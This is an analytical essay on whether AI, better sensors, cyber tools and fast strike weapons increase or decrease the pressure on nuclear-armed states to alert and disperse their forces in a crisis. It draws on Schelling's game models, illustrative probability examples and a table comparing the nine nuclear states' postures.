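# How emerging technologies could change the pressure to alert and disperse nuclear forces in a crisis

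## What nuclear alerts and dispersal are

A nuclear alert is an ordered increase in the readiness of nuclear forces above their normal level. Dispersal means moving those forces away from their usual bases so that a single attack cannot destroy them all. A nuclear-armed state's day-to-day posture is the usual readiness and location of its forces, and the state has plans to change that posture in a crisis. Alerts and dispersal protect weapons from attack, but to other states they can look like preparation to use those weapons.

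Suppose that a week into a crisis, an adviser tells the leader of a nuclear-armed state that most of the country's mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire its missiles, are still in their garrisons. The adviser adds that the rival knows where the garrisons are and that a strike could destroy the launchers there. If the leader orders the launchers to disperse, they could be in the forest by morning. But the rival's satellites would probably photograph the empty garrisons by the afternoon, and nobody can predict how the rival's leader would react. The question is whether AI, and the sensors, networks and weapons that militaries use with it, put more or less pressure on a leader in this position to give the order.

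The adviser is worried about survivability, the share of a nuclear force that would remain usable after an enemy's first strike. A state needs enough surviving weapons for a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation after absorbing an attack. An enemy hoping to prevent that retaliation would use counterforce attacks, which target nuclear forces instead of cities. The survival of mobile missiles depends heavily on where the launchers are when the attack comes. In *The ICBM Basing Question*, Hobson compared ways of basing American and Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). He judged mobile missiles stable if they spread randomly over large areas of land, but not if they bunch at known garrisons.

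Around 1990, Soviet planners expected their mobile missiles to hit up to 80 targets in retaliation. The figure comes from a staff note, *Справка по ракетным комплексам мобильного базирования* ("A note on mobile missile systems"), translated by Podvig (2021), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. The Soviet Union then had 243 road-mobile missiles with one warhead each and 24 rail-mobile missiles with ten each, for a total of 483 warheads. On a normal day, about 20 percent of the regiments were on patrol or at field positions. Podvig thinks the planners' figure probably counts only the missiles on patrol, which were about 50 road-mobile missiles and one train carrying three missiles, with 80 warheads in total.

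At the highest readiness, the share in the field would rise to 100 percent. If an attacker destroyed everything in garrison and found nothing in the field, the order to disperse would raise the number of surviving warheads from about 80 to as many as 483. No real dispersal would go that well, but the possible sixfold gain partly explains why a military might want the order early.

### The steps a state can take

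The quickest step changes only what crews do. The United States grades readiness on a scale of "defence conditions", from DEFCON 5 in peacetime to DEFCON 1 when war is imminent. Bruce Blair was on duty in an underground launch capsule in Montana when American forces went to DEFCON 3 in October 1973. He recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* that he and his fellow officer made sure the blast doors were closed, took their launch keys and code cards out of the safe and laid them on the console. Off shift, they had to stay at home until the alert ended two days later. Such measures take minutes, and crews can reverse them by putting the keys back in the safe. A rival would struggle to notice them without intercepting the orders.

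An alert changes little for missiles in silos, because the United States and Russia already keep them ready to launch within minutes. Taking them off alert is slower. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) cites an official history in which maintenance crews needed no more than two days to take 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert in 1991. In 1994, US Strategic Command estimated that doing the same for a force of 580 would take about four days.

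Bombers need more work to put on alert. Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia could arm them in hours or days. In the 1973 alert, one American pilot, Ed MacNeil, was called at 1:30 in the morning and did not have his FB-111A ready until 6:30 that evening. He later wrote that the next logical step would have been to send some of the aircraft to other airfields. He thought the flight would be risky because he had slept less than two hours in 36, the weather was poor at both bases, and the aircraft was heavier than any he had flown. Crews load bombers and take off in the open, where satellites can photograph them. Commanders can recall bombers easily, but keeping them aloft is dangerous. The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock from 1961 and stopped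 in 1968 after several accidents (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016).

Sending missile submarines to sea moves them out of port, where they are large targets in a known place, and makes them the hardest part of the nuclear force to find. How soon a submarine can sail depends on its condition, and one in overhaul cannot sail. A rival who photographs the base can count the submarines that have left, but then loses track of them. Reversing the dispersal means bringing them back to the same exposed piers.

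Mobile launchers can be on the road within hours, and they quickly become hard to destroy. In 1988, the United States was planning to put its Peacekeeper missiles on railway cars. *The Case for Mobile ICBMs*, published that year in Air & Space Forces Magazine, estimated that destroying the trains three hours after they set out would take more warheads than the Soviet Union was expected to have on its entire force of SS-18s, its heavy silo-based missiles. A Soviet division of 36 road-mobile missiles had 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometres to hide in, and forest canopy hinders detection even from space, as the Russian International Affairs Council points out.

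It is harder to conceal that mobile missile launchers have left their base than to conceal where they have gone. The Federation of American Scientists says Russian missile bases are relatively easy to observe from above, and describes one near Novosibirsk where the launchers have no garages and stand outside, usually under camouflage. Launchers can drive back as easily as they left, but they cannot stay out indefinitely. Even routine patrols carry risks, and Soviet planners considered halving the number of regiments on patrol because they feared sabotage and accidents.

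The remaining step is to take warheads out of storage and join them to missiles. Russia keeps the warheads for its shorter-range missiles apart from the launchers. When ordered to raise readiness, specialist troops load the warheads, still in their containers, onto trucks and drive them to a meeting point, apparently away from the missile base, where they fit them to the missiles. The troops can probably keep warheads in the field for days, perhaps weeks, before returning them to storage. During the war in Ukraine, The Japan Times (2022) quoted Podvig as expecting satellites or other means to detect such a movement, and put the likely warning at hours or even days.

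It is a little uncertain how firmly that separation still holds. In December 2024 President Putin called for keeping non-strategic nuclear forces on constant alert, but he did not make clear whether he meant launchers or warheads. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia fits the warheads to their launchers in normal times.

States cannot disperse missiles in fixed silos, but they can avoid losing them through launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. This requires no conspicuous movement, but it leaves a leader only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. Dispersal gives the leader time to wait and find out, but the rival may see the forces move.

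### Why a state alerts, and why a rival cannot easily tell

Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, gives three reasons a government might change the posture of its nuclear forces: it intends to launch, it wants to show how grave the situation is in order to deter or coerce, or it expects an attack and wants more of its forces to survive. One order can serve several of these purposes, and Perkovich adds that leaders may not be clear about what they intend.

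Perkovich's example is the Soviet alert of March 1969, when Moscow raised the readiness of its missile forces in the Far East for several days after border clashes with China. Writing decades later, the historian Michael Gerson, whose study Perkovich relies on, found no available evidence that Moscow seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, and concluded that its nuclear threats were meant to push Beijing into negotiations. Chinese leaders at the time had to guess what Moscow intended.

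Seven months later, President Nixon ordered an American alert purely as a message. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, used declassified documents to show that he wanted to convince Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war in Vietnam. According to Perkovich, the alert appears to have influenced neither government. Some alerts fit none of the three reasons. On September 11, 2001, according to Blair, American authorities went to DEFCON 3 because it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases, and the order also put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert.

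Observers can't easily tell why a state is dispersing its missiles, because a launcher that has driven into a forest is safer there and can also fire from there. Dispersal is weaker evidence of a planned attack than it first seems. Soviet road-mobile missiles, for example, could launch from their garrison shelters at a moment's notice, so driving them out before a surprise attack would only have given the plan away. But a state about to strike first would also want to protect the rest of its force from retaliation.

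Routine exercises also make dispersal harder to interpret. On March 1, 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian defence ministry announced that Yars mobile missiles had moved to new positions in the Irkutsk region, with over 1,000 troops and about 100 pieces of equipment. The ministry called it an exercise, according to Interfax's *Yars missiles redeployed in course of patrolling mission in Irkutsk region* (2022). Reuters, reporting on a later drill in the Volga region, described similar manoeuvres of the previous year as a nuclear warning to the West. Army Recognition reported that crews in Siberia rehearsed night moves and the dispersal of missile battalions in December 2025, again as a planned exercise. An analyst would have trouble telling from a photograph of such a column whether it was on a routine exercise or meant as a warning.

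An observer who sees a force moving may not know whether it is nuclear. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that all Chinese, Russian and American aircraft with a nuclear mission can also carry conventional weapons, and that China and Russia have ground-launched ballistic missiles that can carry either type of weapon.

Perkovich expects a real move towards nuclear use to involve deliberate changes to both delivery systems and warheads, along with some demand on the other side. But Kristensen and McKinzie (2012), in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, think that if the United States or Russia surged and dispersed its forces in a crisis as planned, the other would very probably see this as preparation to strike and ready its own forces. That would be a failure of crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by readying to strike first.

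The Obama administration considered lowering alert levels in 2010 but decided against it because a rival might attack in a crisis before the forces had returned to alert. Kristensen and McKinzie call this a straw man. They argue that existing plans already have both sides raising readiness in a crisis, so if a race to alert is dangerous, the danger already exists. Their argument seems to show that high peacetime alert does not remove the problem, but not that starting from a lower level would make the race any safer. For that, they rely on a separate argument about how states could structure their forces.

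### The technologies and the claim under test

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn leaders, link them to their forces and carry their orders. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count over 250 components in the American system, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. The system has to meet an "always/never" requirement, which means that a presidential launch order must always get through and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order.

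Emerging disruptive technologies (EDTs) are new technologies that analysts expect to change military power. In *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022) listed six families they thought would matter between 2025 and 2030: artificial intelligence, AI-enabled cyber operations, cheaper satellites and space weapons, autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons and quantum technology. Sorting these by what they do is more useful to a leader deciding about alerts.

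Some emerging technologies improve sensing. Machine learning can process far more satellite and drone data than human analysts can, which may help to find a rival's launchers or to establish that the rival is not preparing an attack. Other technologies affect communications, either by letting networks repair themselves or by giving an enemy better ways to break in. Decision-support software assesses a situation or proposes options to decision-makers, who risk automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The rest concern fast or precise strike, including manoeuvring hypersonic missiles that may evade early-warning systems.

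Durkalec and colleagues argue that emerging technologies could "create or ameliorate the perceived need" for nuclear alerts and force movements. They say the effect depends on a state's nuclear posture and capabilities. Leaders who fear a fast-moving attack could have strong incentives to put their forces on high alert and disperse them, which could send a strong nuclear message unintentionally. An unintended signal is a message that a rival reads into a step taken for another reason, such as protecting forces. In other circumstances, better monitoring of their own weapons and communication links could give leaders enough confidence to leave their forces where they are.

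The claim is almost impossible to refute because it allows for both outcomes. Testing it requires specifying which technology is involved, who has it, and what kind of force it would be used against. The word "perceived" matters because a leader who wrongly believes that the rival can find every launcher is under the same pressure as one who is right. Testing the claim therefore also requires evidence of what leaders believe, in addition to facts about sensors and missiles.

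The evidence comes in several kinds and varies in quality. Theory can be used to predict whether the pressure should rise or fall under given assumptions, while doctrine and force data show which states have launchers to move or warheads to fit. Historical cases show what leaders did and what their rivals noticed, though with older technology. Other studies calculate whether dispersed launchers can still hide, or have people or language models play through a crisis with nothing real at stake. Official records show what militaries say they will and will not let AI do. Crises since 2022 provide a few observations of actual behaviour, mostly by outsiders, and surveys show where experts disagree.

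## Theory: how technology changes the case for alerting and dispersing

The theory of why readying nuclear forces can be dangerous owes most to the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rivals who both prefer peace could still go to war because each fears that the other is about to attack. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), which introduces the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

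### Reciprocal fear

Schelling's first model gives each side a score for every outcome. Peace scores 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5, so neither side has a reason to start a war. He then supposes that each side has some known chance of attacking anyway, through irrationality or a mistake. If that chance is 20 percent for both, each side's expected score is 0.64 for holding back and 0.4 for attacking, so both hold back. If it is 80 percent, the expected score is 0.04 for holding back and 0.1 for attacking, so both attack.

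Holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of an irrational attack by the rival is below 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack. With *h* at 0.5, a side can tolerate a suspicion of up to 50 percent. In this model, the two sides' fears do not feed on each other, contrary to what Schelling had expected. If the original suspicion is not enough to make either side attack, thinking about what the other side thinks does not change that.

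Technology can change *h* in this model. If better sensors and faster missiles raised *h* to 0.9, making a surprise attack almost as good as peace, a suspicion of just over 10 percent would be enough to start a war. An alert has the opposite effect because it makes surprise harder to achieve. If the attacker has only an even chance of surprise, the value of attacking falls by half and the tolerable suspicion rises to 55 percent. Schelling concluded that a state may even gain by paying for its rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

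Fears do compound in his second model, which adds an imperfect warning system. The system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that becomes more afraid will act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has more to fear and also starts acting on weaker evidence. Both would be safer if they agreed to demand stronger evidence, but neither could check that the other was complying, because the standard depends largely on how people will interpret the data when it arrives. Presumably, neither could check a threshold set in software either.

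Schelling's remedy was to make retaliatory forces survivable. In a Western gunfight, the man who draws first wins, so both have a reason to draw. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain much by going first or need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. He therefore judged forces by what would survive an attack. By that measure, 200 safe bombers may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving.

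The size of a force matters too. Schelling imagined a state that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, facing a rival whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of its own. If the state has 200 missiles, the rival needs just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the rival needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. By this reasoning, a state with a large force can leave more of it exposed than a state with a small force can before it has to worry about losing its deterrent.

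Dispersing forces only in an emergency provides some of this protection without the daily cost. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* recommended sending America's B-47 bombers, which stood close together on a few bases, to other domestic airfields in an emergency.

### Why a protective alert can still alarm a rival

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, or make it feel less safe. An alert that sends missile launchers out of their garrisons could deter a rival or alarm it, depending on the rival's motives. A rival that was tempted to attack because the launchers were exposed has less to gain once they have left. But if the rival had no wish to attack and worries mainly about being hit first, seeing the missiles leave gives it more reason to worry.

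Schelling describes a case, taken from a press conference by the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, in which meteors or electronic interference appear on Soviet radar screens and Soviet bombers take off towards the United States as a precaution. American bombers likewise take off towards the Soviet Union. The two fleets notice each other over the Arctic, and each side concludes that the attack is real. Schelling thought the two governments would have a few hours at best to arrange a withdrawal that both could verify. Each would have to prove where its forces were, because saying that it had no hostile intent would not be enough.

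States also cannot sustain some of the measures they take on warning. Schelling's examples include putting more aircraft in the air, keeping crews on duty around the clock, and grounding civilian flights so that radar operators have less to sort through. A rival planning to attack might wait until the fuel is gone and the pilots are tired. Knowing this, the alerted state might be tempted to strike before its readiness fades. Schelling suggested accepting a lower level of alert that lasts longer, and using the time to negotiate. Dispersed mobile launchers have similarly limited endurance.

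The danger of an alert can be part of its purpose. Schelling argued that accidental war becomes more likely in a crisis, when forces are on alert and everyone is quick to react. An aggressor who understands this may decide not to start the crisis. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and noted that it can exist whether or not anyone intends it. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of Schelling's work, because Schelling recommended exploiting the risk of unintended war but also wanted to reduce it.

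### Sorting the effects of new technology

Schelling was writing about bombers, early missiles and radar. Durkalec and colleagues sort the effects of newer technologies into those on the context of a nuclear decision and those on the choices available. Context covers the conditions that affect how a leader decides without changing what the leader wants. For example, people take bigger gambles to avoid losing a sum of money than to win the same sum.

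They divide context into three abilities, and the first is awareness of what is happening. Autonomous drones could move quickly to a new area, and AI could analyse what they collect, giving a leader a more current picture of the rival's forces. But the leader may trust the picture too much because it looks objective, especially if nobody can explain how the software produced it. Intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the leader's own staff might also use different algorithms and reach contradictory conclusions.

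The second is the ability to deliberate. Studies of military options typically take days to months. Decision-support software could produce options continuously as events change, but an enemy's hypersonic missiles or drone swarms could leave less time to consider those options. The third is control of one's own forces. Self-repairing networks and more resilient satellites could reassure a leader that orders will get through, but an enemy could cut the links by combining cyber operations, precise conventional weapons and anti-satellite weapons.

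The choices side of the framework covers the benefits, escalation risks and operational needs of each option. New technologies might reduce the benefit of a nuclear alert by giving a leader other ways to show resolve, such as testing an anti-satellite weapon or temporarily disabling some air defences through a cyber operation. But the rival might not notice these signals, or might not be impressed by reversible damage. More reliable channels between governments could lower the escalation risk by helping a state explain what its alert means. The risk would rise if the state also interfered with the rival's nuclear communications and blinded its satellites during a nuclear exercise, because the rival could take this for preparation to attack.

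Technology could raise or lower the perceived need to alert and disperse, which is one of a state's operational needs. Some technologies could lower it. Durkalec and colleagues suggest that a state could use quantum sensors and autonomous anti-submarine aircraft to test how well its own submarines hide, and that better air and missile defences could make it harder for a strike to reach its targets.

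The framework works better as a checklist than as a prediction. Its summary table crosses these six factors with five decisions, from sending a nuclear signal to waging all-out nuclear war, and all 30 cells contain both a plus and a minus. A technology can have a clear effect on context without having a clear effect on alerts. Better awareness should calm a leader whose rival is doing nothing, but it gives a leader whose rival is loading its bombers a good reason to disperse. Durkalec and colleagues acknowledge that technologies used together may have effects that nobody could deduce from studying each one alone, and that technology alone is unlikely to decide what a leader does.

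### A worked example: should the launchers leave?

A toy model makes some of the conditions explicit. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate any real risk.

Suppose all of a state's launchers are in garrison, where a rival's attack would certainly destroy them. The chance that the rival attacks during the crisis, *p*, is 1 percent, so the chance of losing the force is also 1 percent. Dispersing the launchers adds *q* = 1 percentage point to the chance of attack, because the rival may misread the move. An attack on the dispersed force disarms the state with probability *d*, so the chance of losing the force becomes (*p* + *q*) × *d*. Dispersal lowers that chance only if *d* is below *p*/(*p* + *q*), which here is 50 percent.

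| Decision | Chance of attack | Chance of losing the force |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in garrison | 1% | 1% |
| Disperse, *q* = +1 point, *d* = 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Disperse, *q* = +1 point, *d* = 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Disperse, *q* = −0.5 points, *d* = 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Disperse, *q* = −0.5 points, *d* = 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Dispersal cuts the chance of losing the force to a fifth of what it was when launchers hide well, but raises it when they hide badly. In both cases it doubles the chance of a nuclear attack on the country, which is easy to overlook in a briefing that covers only survivability. How much this matters depends on how much worse an attack is when the country cannot retaliate. If the attack itself counts as one unit of harm, then even with *d* at 10 percent, dispersal is worth it only if losing the ability to retaliate would add more than 1.25 units. A general responsible for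 the missiles might well think it does, but a head of government responsible for the cities might disagree.

The last two rows of the table allow *q* to be negative, because a safer force is a less tempting target. If dispersal cuts the chance of attack to 0.5 percent, the state is better off on both counts, even if the launchers hide badly. The sign of *q* depends on why the rival might attack. It is more likely to be negative if the rival is looking for an opportunity, and positive if the rival is afraid. The sign could also change within a day, because a rival that sees the first launchers leave may think its opportunity will last only a few more hours.

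Threats to garrisons and threats to moving launchers have very different effects in the model, although discussions of new technology often group them together as threats to survivability. Faster or more precise missiles make an attack more likely to destroy launchers in garrison. The example above assumes that this chance is already 100 percent. If shelters and air defences lowered it to 40 percent, staying put would carry a 0.4 percent chance of losing the force, and dispersal would help only if *d* were below 20 percent. The case for dispersing therefore gets stronger as garrisons become more vulnerable.

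Tracking moving launchers raises *d*, which weakens the case for dispersing. It may also raise *q*, since launchers that the rival can follow are still a tempting target. A leader who believes the launchers are no safer in the forest than in garrison has little reason to send them there, but may still worry about losing them and turn to launch on warning instead. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the Texas National Security Review lists this among the likely responses to new threats against nuclear forces, along with greater emphasis on striking first and advance permission for field commanders to use nuclear weapons. All of these would be harder to see by satellite than a column of launchers, and probably more dangerous. Less dispersal in a crisis would therefore not necessarily mean that leaders felt less pressure.

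Threats to communications do not fit neatly into either category. A dispersed launcher that survives but never receives an order cannot retaliate. Dispersal does not fix this, and may make it worse if launchers have fewer ways to receive orders in the field than at base. Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, warn that a state that fears losing its command systems might feel compelled to launch first. They add that rivals who are unsure whether the state still controls its weapons may plan for the worst and raise their own alert levels.

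The hardest problem for policy may be that the same sensors can be used for both reassurance and targeting. Schelling saw this in proposals for mutual inspection. If missiles become accurate enough to hit anything the enemy can locate, the safety of each side's own missiles depends on concealment, and inspectors who can confirm that missiles are not preparing to launch also know where they are. He recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilised a large part of the American B-36 bomber force, and thought it better for neither side to know exactly when the other was so vulnerable. A satellite network that watches mobile launchers all day would reassure its owner but give the other state a reason to fear for its launchers.

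### A second example: how much to believe an alarm

Leaders would feel less need to disperse early if they trusted their warning systems to detect an incoming attack. How far they should trust an alarm depends on how common attacks and false alarms are. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 10,000, and that the warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million such days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is 99 out of about 1,099, or 9 percent.

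Now suppose better software cuts false alarms to a tenth. Over the same million days there would be about 100 false alarms, and the chance that any one alarm is real would rise to about 50 percent. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 percent, by contrast, would hardly change that chance.

When a warning system produces fewer false alarms, each remaining alarm is harder to dismiss. Suppose a leader would order the launchers out whenever an attack seemed at least 40 percent likely. In quiet times, the leader would ignore every alarm from the old system but act on every alarm from the new one, about half of which would be false. The leader would then respond to real attacks that would previously have been ignored, but would also order mistaken alerts that never happened before. Schelling made a similar point about his own model, in which some improvements in warning technology lead both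 sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

If the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 100 in a crisis, even the old system's alarms are 91 percent likely to be real, and the new system's 99 percent. A leader would probably act on either, so the new system now has a clear advantage, because over a 30-day crisis it would reduce the chance of at least one false alarm from about 3 percent to 0.3 percent. But the 1 in 100 is the leader's own guess, and a rival's dispersal would tend to raise it. If the rival moved its launchers only to protect them, the leader will trust alarms much more than they deserve. One side's protective alert can therefore make the other side's false alarm more dangerous.

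A second warning system helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first system's. Two such systems with the old error rates would both give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days, and an alarm from both, even in quiet times, would be about 99 percent likely to be real. Radar and infrared satellites come close to independence because they detect different things. Two AI systems might share the same mistakes if they were trained on the same material. That could happen because, as the *Introduction* points out, there are very few real nuclear crises to train on, so developers may have to use simulations and war games. Independent systems will sometimes disagree, so a state that wants an independent check has to accept some of the contradictory advice that worries Durkalec and colleagues.

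All of this assumes that people treat an alarm as evidence and weigh it against what they already know. Automation bias would lead them to treat an alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real as nearly certain, while distrust would lead them to ignore one with a 50 percent chance. The Introduction predicts that opinion about new systems will swing between these extremes until people have more experience with them, but nobody can get much experience with warnings of nuclear attack.

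The timing of the warning matters as much as its accuracy. Sensors that detect missiles in flight give a leader perhaps half an hour, and often less. That is enough time to launch, but generally not enough to disperse mobile launchers that need hours to get on the road. Trust in this kind of warning therefore supports launch on warning, but to keep launchers in garrison safely, a leader needs to trust that intelligence will reveal the rival's preparations hours or days ahead. AI that sorts satellite images could help, unless the rival can prepare without visible signs. Ford, writing for the Hudson Institute, suggests that governments should focus on maximising the time leaders have to decide, and treat proposals to take weapons off alert as just one part of that. By this standard, a technology is useful if it lets the leader in the example wait until tomorrow to decide.

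### The limits of the theory

Theory can show whether a technology should raise or lower the pressure to alert and disperse, and under what conditions, but not how large the effect is or how likely those conditions are. The historical evidence for the theory is also weaker than its influence suggests. Gavin argues that Schelling and his colleagues relied on a simplistic reading of the past. They took Pearl Harbor as the model of a surprise attack, although American leaders had known for months that their demands made war with Japan very likely. Their model of a war caused by mobilisation schedules was 1914, which most historians now see as the result of deliberate political decisions. Gavin finds little evidence that accidents or surprise attacks, driven mainly by military considerations, have been primary causes of modern wars.

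This doesn't refute the theory. Nuclear missiles leave far less time for politics than the armies of 1914 did, and Gavin accepts that the early strategists had real reasons to worry. But if wars come mainly from political decisions, *p* and *q* depend less on sensors and missiles than on what the two governments want and think of each other, which the model does not explain.

The answer can also change with small differences in numbers that nobody knows. In the first example, dispersal looked like a good way to protect the force when *d* was 10 percent. If the original chance of attack were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and the rival's misreading still added one percentage point, dispersal would protect the force only if *d* were below about 9 percent. With *d* still at 10 percent, dispersing the launchers would make an attack 11 times more likely and leave them slightly less safe than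 in their garrisons.

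## Doctrine and force data: how the pressure differs between nuclear states

The imaginary state in the worked example had every launcher in garrison, so its leader faced one large decision. Real states deploy their nuclear forces in very different ways. France has nearly all its warheads on submarines or at air bases, while Pakistan stores all its warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 of these were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, including between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert. Nearly all the warheads on high alert were American or Russian, and the rest were British or French.

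These differences affect how early a leader has to order an alert. Suppose a warhead needs a day to get from storage to its missile, and the launcher then needs three hours to reach a hiding place. The leader has to give the order at least 27 hours before an attack, based on intelligence or a guess. An armed missile in a silo needs only minutes of preparation. Technology can change both the preparation time and the warning time. Solid fuel shortens preparation, better satellites may lengthen the warning, and a rival's faster missiles shorten it.

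The table compares the nine nuclear-armed states. The warhead figures come from Kristensen and Korda, and "deployed" includes weapons stored at bases with operational forces. The column on orders covers nuclear use, because most governments do not publish who may raise an alert. The last column is a judgement about where each force is most exposed.

| State | Deployed / usable warheads | Ready day to day | What must move or be assembled | Time needed, as far as public | Who can order use | Technology that bears hardest |
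|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 / 3,700 | 400 silo missiles; 4–5 submarines on "hard alert" | Other submarines; bombers | Silos: minutes. Other submarines: hours or days. Bombers: not public | President | Long-range precise strike on bomber bases |
| Russia | 1,796 / 4,400 | Missiles in silos and on submarines | Mobile launchers in garrison; bombers; shorter-range warheads | Silos: minutes. Launchers: hours. Bombers and shorter-range warheads: hours or days | President, with one of two senior officials | Satellite and drone tracking of launchers |
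| China | 34 / 620 (uncertain) | Possibly a submarine and a few missile units | Most warheads; mobile launchers | Not public | Central Military Commission | Tracking of launchers; its own early-warning system |
| France | 280 / 290 | At least one submarine at sea | Other submarines; about 50 aircraft | Not public | President | Submarine detection |
| Britain | 120 / 225 | One submarine with about 40 warheads | Up to two more submarines | Several days' notice to fire | Prime minister | Submarine detection |
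| India | 12 / 190 (uncertain) | Possibly one submarine, at times | Most warheads; missiles; aircraft | Not public | Political council under the prime minister | Precise strike on bases |
| Pakistan | 0 / 170 | No assembled weapons | All warheads; missiles; aircraft | Not public | National Command Authority under the prime minister | Surveillance combined with precise conventional strike |
| North Korea | 0 / 60 | Not public | Probably all warheads; mobile launchers | Not public | Kim Jong Un | Strikes on leaders and communications |
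| Israel | 0 / 90 | Probably no assembled weapons | Warheads; missiles; aircraft | Not public | Not public | Hard to judge |

### Large forces with exposed parts

An American president probably has less need to disperse forces than any other leader. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four or five missile submarines are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas at any time, and that another four or five could reach full alert in hours or days. Each submarine carries about 90 warheads, so those on hard alert carry 360 to 450 in total, more than the entire arsenal of any country except the United States, Russia and China. Another 400 warheads are on Minuteman III missiles in silos, which crews can fire within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*.

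The bombers are more exposed. During the Cold War they waited on alert beside the runway, according to the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent*. Today they normally carry no nuclear weapons, and all the nuclear-capable ones are based at three sites. Since 2019, crews have practised scattering to smaller airfields in a crisis, including some in Canada. Kristensen and colleagues point out that this could fail against an enemy with enough long-range weapons to hit many airfields at once, especially airfields with refuelling tankers. It could also fail if the enemy can find and strike the aircraft before they can launch their own attack. AI that sorts satellite images would make this second kind of failure more likely.

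The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that missile silos protect the bombers. Without the silos, it says, an enemy might be tempted to destroy the bombers and the submarines in port with relatively few weapons. The number of targets gives this some support, because an attacker would have to hit only three bomber bases and two submarine bases, instead of those five bases and 450 silos (50 of which are empty but usable). But the submarines at sea would survive such an attack, which makes it less tempting. The silos also create pressure, because a president who expects to lose the missiles has to consider launching them on warning of an attack.

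This pressure grows with the number of warheads in each silo. Each American silo missile carries one. Russia's 40 SS-18s can carry up to ten each, or 400 in total, although Russia has probably loaded fewer. A rival gains much more by destroying one of those silos, so Russian leaders have more reason to launch those missiles before they are hit. The United States could also put more warheads on its silo missiles, because New START, the treaty that limited both countries' deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. The US Air Force says it is ready to do so, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

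The Air Force is also ready to restore nuclear capability to the 30 B-52 bombers that now carry only conventional weapons. An analyst with a good photograph can now tell these bombers from the nuclear-capable version by checking for external fins about 30 centimetres long. American bomber deployments abroad usually mix the two versions, and Kristensen and colleagues worry that a rival could misread a conventional signal as a nuclear one. If every B-52 became nuclear-capable, even perfect image recognition could not rule out a nuclear mission.

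Russia has much more to move. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 198 mobile intercontinental missiles and 126 in silos. The mobile missiles could carry 558 warheads, about half the total for Russia's land-based missiles. A Russian president may therefore feel pressure both to disperse the mobile missiles and to launch the silo-based ones on warning.

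Better sensors mainly threaten Russia's mobile missiles. Russia has given at least five of its mobile missile divisions the Peresvet laser to cover their movements, and Kristensen and colleagues think one of its roles may be to blind spy satellites. If it works, it could help the launchers hide, but it would also deprive the United States of images that might have shown they were hiding and not preparing to fire.

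Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine directly covers some attacks that use new technology. It lists five situations in which Russia could use nuclear weapons, including an attack on critical infrastructure that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces, and reliable data that a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons has crossed the Russian border. A cyber attack on command links or a very large conventional drone raid might meet these conditions. It is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans to match the doctrine. One missile regiment, at Yurya, appears to have no nuclear warheads and to serve as a backup transmitter of launch codes in case Russia loses its command links.

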